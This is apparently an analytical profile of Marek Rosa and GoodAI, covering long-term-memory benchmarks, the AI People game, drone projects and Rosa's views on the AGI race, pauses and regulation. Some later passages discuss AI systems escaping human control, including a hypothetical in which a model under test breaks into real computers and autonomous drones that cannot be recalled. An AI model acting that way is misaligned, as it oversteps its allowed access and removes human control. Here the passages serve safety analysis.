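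The external memory helped most when the conversation no longer fitted into the model's window. The clearest case is Llama 3, whose score at the longest span rose from almost nothing to nearly 5 points. But at 120,000 tokens, GPT-4 turbo and Claude 3 Opus both did better without the added memory. The gap for GPT-4 turbo is smaller than the standard deviation of about one point, but the early advantage over GPT-4 turbo did not reappear at a similar length. The paper's summary, that short-context models with memory do as well as or better than those with larger contexts, overstates the results, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of a million tokens and no added memory, beat every memory agent from 32,000 tokens upwards.

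GoodAI's memory system outscored two systems from outside the company. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model and a span of 500,000 tokens, it scored 4.7, against 3.6 for MemoryBank and 2.0 for MemGPT. MemGPT lets the model decide when to read and write memories. In the February tests, it had often sent no answer because the model had not called the function needed to send one.

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues concede that three repetitions are not very reliable and that the automatic grading sometimes went wrong. They also saw early answers shape later ones. An agent that began by reciting the whole shopping list after every change usually kept doing so and succeeded in all three repetitions. The repetitions were not really independent, since they took place in the same conversation.

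The models in the table are long out of date, but newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Beyond a Million Tokens*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, has 2,000 questions about conversations of up to 10 million tokens, whereas *Beyond Prompts* had a maximum of 500,000. Even models with context windows of a million tokens struggled as the conversations got longer. Adding three kinds of memory, including a scratchpad, improved on the strongest alternatives by 3.5% to 12.69% on average, depending on the model. This is independent support for the general approach, though the researchers tested their own system, not GoodAI's.

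Another ICLR paper, *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, tested agents on accurate retrieval, learning during use, understanding long stretches of text, and selective forgetting. None of the current methods mastered all four. Selective forgetting resembles the shopping list problem.

### How AI People worked

GoodAI's main product for these agents was AI People, a game in which LLMs control the non-player characters (NPCs). Rosa regarded games as a safe place to test agents. In most games, designers script what NPCs do. According to Rosa (2024, *AI People*), this game instead writes a prompt with the scene, the characters, their biographies and any relevant memories. The LLM replies with actions for the characters, and the game carries them out, then stores new memories for later prompts. If an action fails, the game reports the error to the LLM and asks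 for a correction.

In Rosa's favourite example from the Forbes interview, a player tells a married woman that he saw her husband kissing another woman. She confronts her husband, they argue, and she chases him with a frying pan. In another run, the husband convinces her that the player made it up, and she goes after the player instead. Rosa stressed that nobody had scripted either ending. In the loop above, the accusation goes into the wife's memory, the next prompt includes it along with her personality, and the LLM picks an action such as talking to the husband or attacking him. The game only has to implement the actions themselves, such as walking, talking and swinging a pan.

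The LLM's text doesn't always match the state of the game. Characters sometimes referred to things that had never happened, such as handing the player an item. The error message helps when the LLM outputs an impossible action, but not when a character only talks about an action that never happened.

The characters were also less free than the example suggests. Rosa said in 2023 that his team had to nudge them towards extreme behaviour, since a real wife would probably not react within seconds. By 2024 the game had an "AI Director" that steered events into a plot. The creator of each scenario wrote a background and a list of objectives, which the characters followed one by one. The dialogue and many of the actions were new each time, but the story often followed a set outline.

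### From the promised release to the closure

In April 2023 Rosa said the game was basically done and would "certainly" come out that year, but it didn't. GoodAI announced AI People on 29 April 2024, still without a release date. On 19 September 2024 the company released an alpha, an early test version, and let players in from a waiting list. In October Rosa (2024) reported that the company had temporarily removed the list, so anyone could register.

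GoodAI's *AI People Alpha Officially Released!* (2024) calls the alpha essentially a proof of concept. It had three maps and more than ten ready-made scenarios, and players could write and share their own. Sessions lasted ten minutes at most and had no goals. The game was not on Steam, the largest store for PC games, where *Space Engineers* had found its players.

A subscription cost $10 a month and came with 1,000 credits, which paid for the LLM running in a data centre. Players who used them up could buy more. This was an awkward way to sell a game because every conversation cost GoodAI money, and the most enthusiastic players cost it the most. GoodAI hoped to avoid this expense by running the model on the player's own computer, and on 5 December 2024 it released an update that let people play offline without using credits. Offline players needed a graphics card with at least 12 GB of memory,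 of which the language model took 8 GB, and had to read the characters' lines instead of hearing them (GoodAI).

A week later, GoodAI released an update to the characters' long-term memory. It introduced the update by asking players whether they had noticed NPCs forgetting what they were doing or the details of recent conversations (GoodAI's *AI in Games*). Long-term memory had been one of the game's main selling points since the April announcement, but players had little chance to benefit from it in ten-minute sessions. For this reason, GoodAI planned to introduce sessions after the alpha that would last for days.

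Independent reviews are scarce. Nigel Powell tried the game soon after it opened to the public and wrote about it in *AI is coming for gaming* for Tom's Guide. He found it interesting to meet characters with spontaneous thoughts, and thought the game offered a glimpse of what might come. But he found the gameplay "very rudimentary" and the plots very basic. The characters talked mostly about eating, even in a murder mystery. He thought the game was at most a small step up from *The Sims*. This is one person's impression of an early version, but it doesn't fit well with Rosa's hope of founding a new genre.

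GoodAI last updated the game in March 2025, to version 0.4.4. In April it announced that the game would close on the 30th for an indefinite period, while the team reworked it to be more engaging and meaningful (*AI People*, 2025). The public version had been available for a little over seven months, and players could ask for a full refund. GoodAI called the project "very much alive" but gave no date for its return, and it gave no player figures either then or at the launch.

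Rosa's biography still lists AI People among his current projects. In *Marek's Dev Diary* of 3 September 2026, he writes about NPCs in *Space Engineers 2* that warn their allies, take cover and retreat when hurt, but he mentions neither AI People nor language models.

### Drones

The same biography mentions swarms of intelligent drones. GoodAI had begun this work by 2023, when Rosa (2023) described a control station for many kinds of drones and, later, other robots. This station became Groundstation, software that lets one person run several drones without steering each by hand. GoodAI's *Embodied Collectives* lists crime prevention, search and rescue, and wildlife protection as its main uses.

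Groundstation has had real users. Drone News Africa's *South Africa* (2025) reports that from January 2024 GoodAI worked with Community Crime Prevention, a non-profit in the Cape Town suburb of Hout Bay, and Integrated Aerial Systems, a drone services company. GoodAI had approached the non-profit and offered to try the technology. The three organisations flew drones over crime hot spots at night and carried out a dozen operations, one of which led to an arrest. In December 2024 the South African aviation authority approved the software for remote operations, after the team demonstrated it by controlling a drone in South Africa from Prague, 9,500 km away. Community Crime Prevention and Integrated Aerial Systems are best described as partners and users, since the report doesn't show that either paid for the software.

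In 2025 the company turned to making its own hardware. It built a prototype charging dock for small drones, which GoodAI (2025) presented in June. Four engineers then spent four months on Prometheus, a project to fly drones indoors without a pilot or GPS. They built two drones and a dock where the drones could recharge themselves. Each drone maps its surroundings and avoids obstacles as it flies, while an LLM in the cloud interprets instructions such as "search the second floor" and decides what to do next. In November, GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2025) announced a spin-out, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, and a search for a chief executive to run it.

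The introduction to the current *Prometheus* page describes drones that each carry their own AI model and need no outside computing, but the roadmap further down puts that in the third and last phase. For now, an LLM in the cloud controls a real drone, and several drones work together only in simulation. The flights are short, and glass and heavy smoke still cause problems. GoodAI (2026) finished a second prototype in June and was looking for fire brigades, industrial inspectors and other partners to test it. The company is also seeking investors, including defence-focused funds, and says it is open to military uses that fit "European security and democratic values". It has named no customers for Prometheus, but a hardware engineering job it advertised includes building small numbers of drones for early customers.

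## What Rosa has said about AGI safety and the AI race

### Cooperation and a contest, 2017 and 2018

GoodAI wanted to build AGI quickly, but it also worried about what would happen if many developers raced to build it first. On 29 May 2017, the AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI had founded, held a workshop on this race at GoodAI's Prague office. Four of the six participants came from GoodAI and one from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the Precipice*, expected the first AGI to improve so fast that nobody else could catch up. A developer who believes this may fear that slow safety work will lose them the race. Rosa did not co-write the paper, but in *AI Race Avoidance* (2017) he summarised its points with approval and announced a public contest on the problem.

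Others had already raised this concern. Race avoidance was one of the 23 Asilomar principles for AI, which the Future of Life Institute (2017) was discussing one by one that summer. The workshop's title echoes that of *Racing to the precipice* (2016), a paper in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model an AI race mathematically. Each team i has a capability cᵢ and chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ finishes first, and its AGI causes a disaster with probability 1 − sᵢ. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5, while another has 0.6 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the less capable team wins, and its AGI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Adding teams increases the danger, and so, more surprisingly, does telling the teams how capable they and their rivals are.

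Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended that cooperation begin with low-stakes matters, such as training talent together, and build trust from there. They also proposed an anonymous "AI safety helpline" that would let developers use safety research without revealing what they were building. The helpline fits the model well because it would spread knowledge about safety but not about capabilities. Citing the model, they noted that some forms of cooperation might seem sensible but make AI less safe, and they left that question for later work.

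In August 2017, a week after leaders of 116 companies wrote to the UN about autonomous weapons, Rosa told Red Herring he worried that developers might neglect safety in their rush to create the first AGI. He wanted policy in place before "a tipping point". He also said the best way to keep AGI out of a villain's hands was to work hard on algorithms and safety, and "not postpone the development without reason". This is also an argument for racing, because every developer that believes its own intentions are good has a reason to hurry.

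After a second workshop, in Tokyo that October, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that it might be better to guide the race than to avoid it, since competition can motivate people and bring out the best solutions. They hoped for a future in which it would be "okay to come second". They thought people were currently a greater risk than AI, and warned that fearmongering could lead to overregulation. They pointed out that a race can start among people with good motives, such as those who want to build AI "as fast as possible to help humanity", a phrase almost identical to GoodAI's mission statement.

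The contest, the second round of the General AI Challenge, opened in January 2018. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, entrants had to suggest how to stop developers from neglecting safety for speed, and how to stop a small group from keeping the benefits of AGI for itself. They could submit policies, models of the race or frameworks for thinking about it. A panel that included Rosa scored the shortlisted entries from 0 to 3 on each of impact, feasibility, likely acceptance, ethics and novelty.

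The top three entries, which won $3,000 each, were Kesavan Athimoolam's paper on mitigating the race, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's classification of global solutions to the safety problem, and Ehrik Aldana's theory of international coordination. The three runners-up won $2,000 each, and two of them relied on the profession to govern itself. Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho called for a guild of AI engineers. Gordon Worley argued in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (2018) that a self-regulatory organisation might change developers' incentives to favour safety over capabilities.

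The judges found no complete solution among the 59 entries. GoodAI expected the next round to test proposals for robustness against concrete measures of success, but by the end of 2019 Rosa was planning a third round about Badger instead.

In September 2018 GoodAI also published a diagram of possible futures, centred on an imaginary company that builds the first AGI. In one scenario the company fears its rivals, deploys the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) named collaboration as one of the keys to avoiding disaster, and suggested a safety consortium or even a global body called "United AI", by analogy with the United Nations. The contest had failed to solve the problem of finding incentives to cooperate, which GoodAI admitted was still one of the biggest challenges.

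### The 2021 roadmap and the UNESCO recommendation

In its June 2021 research roadmap, GoodAI returned to the danger that a few winners would control AGI. It wrote that community-driven research, like the work its grants funded, might in future play a key role in preventing a monopoly. This was a hope more than a plan, and later events have not supported it. Within two years GoodAI was building its own agents on OpenAI's GPT models. The grants were also an odd way to make the race safer, since safety was not among their suggested topics.

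On 23 November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted UNESCO's non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to GoodAI (2021), its director of AI policy, Marek Havrda, helped draft the text over a year and a half by taking part in regional consultations and supporting the European Commission's joint position. GoodAI credits him with contributions on human agency, cognitive biases and thorough testing of AI systems before deployment. This account of his influence is GoodAI's own. Rosa called the recommendation an excellent basis for the ethics of current AI and for "a strong AI of the future".

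### The Forbes interview of April 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. Rosa told Forbes, in the interview that GoodAI translated, that calls to slow down were "downright foolish". His interviewer had wrongly described the letter as a call for OpenAI to halt development. GoodAI was building on existing GPT models, so it could have continued its work during the pause.

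Rosa objected that six months would solve nothing, and that ten years of "hysteria" had not improved anything. The first point may well be right, but it is an objection to the length of the pause. Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, with a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. The group concedes that governments will probably not listen. Rosa's objection about six months does not apply to this plan, but his argument that safety requires continued training still does.

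Rosa took unemployment seriously. He said AI would do people's jobs faster and more cheaply, and that companies might not even need owners. He expected the effects on society to be "brutal" and said people had to prepare. One of the main arguments for slowing down is that preparation takes time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2026 proposal, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare. Rosa did not explain in the interview how society could prepare without a delay.

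Rosa considered human extinction from AI as remote a possibility as a meteor killing everyone. Published estimates put the risk from AI far higher. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet and about 1 in 10 from AI. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer for AI was 5%. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave a much lower median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100, but this is still 3,800 times Ord's figure for asteroids and comets.

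The AI figures are opinions, whereas astronomers can base their estimates of asteroid risk on crater counts and tracked asteroids. Rosa could fairly say that nobody has a reliable number for AI. But a lack of data only makes the risk uncertain and doesn't show that it is tiny.

His next argument is hard to reconcile with the meteor comparison. He said that if there were billions of autonomous agents in the world, nobody would have a chance to control them. He was reassured that current agents were slow enough to watch in real time and couldn't learn from their mistakes. But GoodAI was trying to remove the second limit. Ten months later, Castillo and colleagues released the LTM Benchmark and said their goal was agents that keep learning from every new experience.

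Rosa proposed continuing to train AI and testing it carefully, arguing that theoretical articles would not produce a working system. He compared this with medicine, where he would not want to take untested drugs but thought heavy regulation slowed development. However, a medical regulator can keep a drug off the market until the tests are done. His analogy therefore supports letting someone outside the company block a release, which goes further than asking developers to be careful.

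Testing can also do harm. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that the first serious AI incident is very likely to happen inside a leading laboratory, for example while it tests a new model. If a laboratory asked a model to break into simulated computers but had mistakenly connected the test to the internet, the model could break into real systems just by following its instructions. People would still learn something from such a test that they could not learn from a theoretical article, which is Rosa's point, but the safety of a test depends on how well it is isolated.

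Rosa's answer was to test agents in games, where mistakes have mild consequences. A game character can do only what the programmers have built, so if the language model writes that a character breaks into a bank's computers, nothing happens unless the game includes that action. In the imagined hacking test, the model has real tools and, by accident, a real network. But Rosa also told Forbes about an agent that writes a program, runs it and rewrites it if it fails. A game offers no protection if the agent's programs can run outside it. And testing a model in a game with only a few harmless actions shows little about what it would do with more dangerous ones.

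### Continuity and change since 2017

Rosa's rejection of a pause in the 2023 Forbes interview was consistent with an earlier outlook. He had opposed needless delay in 2017, and Afanasjeva and colleagues had already preferred working prototypes to purely theoretical arguments and worried about regulation that goes too far.

The larger change is that Rosa no longer included the race in his argument. In 2017 he feared that competition would push developers to deploy AGI before testing it properly. In 2023 he named two main risks, unemployment and extinction, and did not mention competition. A pause covering every major laboratory is one answer to the problem he had set in his own contest, because no developer would lose ground by taking part. He could still have called the pause unworkable because it depends on everyone complying, which would have been a stronger objection than the ones he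 gave Forbes. In 2017 he had asked what to do about those who refuse to cooperate.

GoodAI's mission statement is weaker evidence of any change. In December 2019 Rosa wrote that the company had started with the mission to develop general AI "as fast as possible", to help humanity and understand the universe. The 2021 roadmap's wording was "safe general AI – as fast as possible". By February 2024, the company profile on Rosa's blog again had AGI "as fast as possible", without "safe". This doesn't necessarily show a loss of interest in safety, since the word was also missing in 2019, the year after the company's contest on the AI race. Rosa's current biography on his blog mentions neither speed nor safety, only AGI to help humanity and understand the universe.

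### Regulation, open models and Europe, 2024 to 2026

Rosa wrote two essays for the magazine *Level* in 2024 and reposted both on his blog in October 2025. In *The Risks of Premature AI Regulations* (Rosa, 2025), he attacked what he called AI fear-mongering groups, accusing them of believing that AI will inevitably decide to eliminate humanity and comparing their rhetoric to that of cults. Some people hold views close to this, but the researchers who put the risk at 5% do not think disaster is inevitable. He supported his warning about fear with the plots of two films and suggested that some critics wanted status or personal gain, but neither point affects whether the critics are right.

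His view of actual legislation was milder. He called the EU's AI Act "surprisingly moderate" because it did not require licences for models like ChatGPT or forbid training above a certain amount of computation. The Act instead sets special rules for models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

He also proposed his own principle, the "balance of power". He thought the world would become unstable if one AI system's intelligence exceeded, say, 30% of the combined intelligence of all people and other AI systems. If equal AI systems held practically all the intelligence in the world, there would have to be at least five of them to stay within this limit, because each of four would have a third as much as the other three together, while each of five would have a quarter as much as the rest. Nobody knows how to measure or add up intelligence in this way, so the 30% is best taken as an illustration.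 Rosa thought the balance could come from regulation against monopolies or from spreading powerful AI widely. In a 2022 interview with prg.ai, *Marek Rosa*, he had said that with general AI everything worth automating "can be managed by one system". He may have meant one kind of technology, but the emphasis was on one system rather than a balance among several.

In the other essay, *My opinion about open source AI*, Rosa (2025) preferred to spread AI widely. He acknowledged that users can strip the safeguards from an open model by training it further, and he expected later models to carry out harmful plans as well as describe them. But he argued that a ban would let a small group decide for everyone, which he compared to communism. He wanted good AI systems to fight bad ones, much as the police use their greater resources against gangsters. He admitted that attackers sometimes have the advantage,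 but considered this approach the only solution available.

The comparison with the police partly undermines Rosa's argument. The police can overpower gangsters because a central authority funds them and allows them to use force, but Rosa rejects a worldwide AI institution with that power. His position also differs greatly from GoodAI's "United AI" of 2018, although that body was meant to rely on collaboration rather than force. He has some support on open models from antirez, who believes AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open models the mildest of its risks.

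Rosa's self-imposed ten-year deadline for building AGI passed in 2024. In October 2025 GoodAI published a post about an "Authenticity Economy", a niche for human work in a future where AI and robots could do arguably all jobs better. The post at least begins to address the unemployment problem he had raised with Forbes.

By then he had also taken up European politics. *Strong Europe* (Rosa, 2025) calls for a European army, less regulation and European security that does not depend on outside powers. The post is a short list of aims and does not mention AI, but it helps to explain why the company, which once warned about an AI race, now says it is open to some military uses of its drones.

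In 2017 Rosa told Red Herring that someone could produce millions of cheap, intelligent drones, fit them with explosives and send them to find and destroy targets on their own. Even then he was unsure about a ban on autonomous weapons, and asked in his post on the AI race what would happen if "our enemies don't follow the ban". In 2023 he said he hoped GoodAI's drone work would make the technology more widely available and improve safety where people needed it most. In November 2025 a reader asked how the Prometheus drones could work without a signal if they relied on a language model in the cloud. Rosa answered that the goal was to run the model on the drone itself. That would let a drone keep searching a building after losing contact, but the operator would then have no way to call it back.
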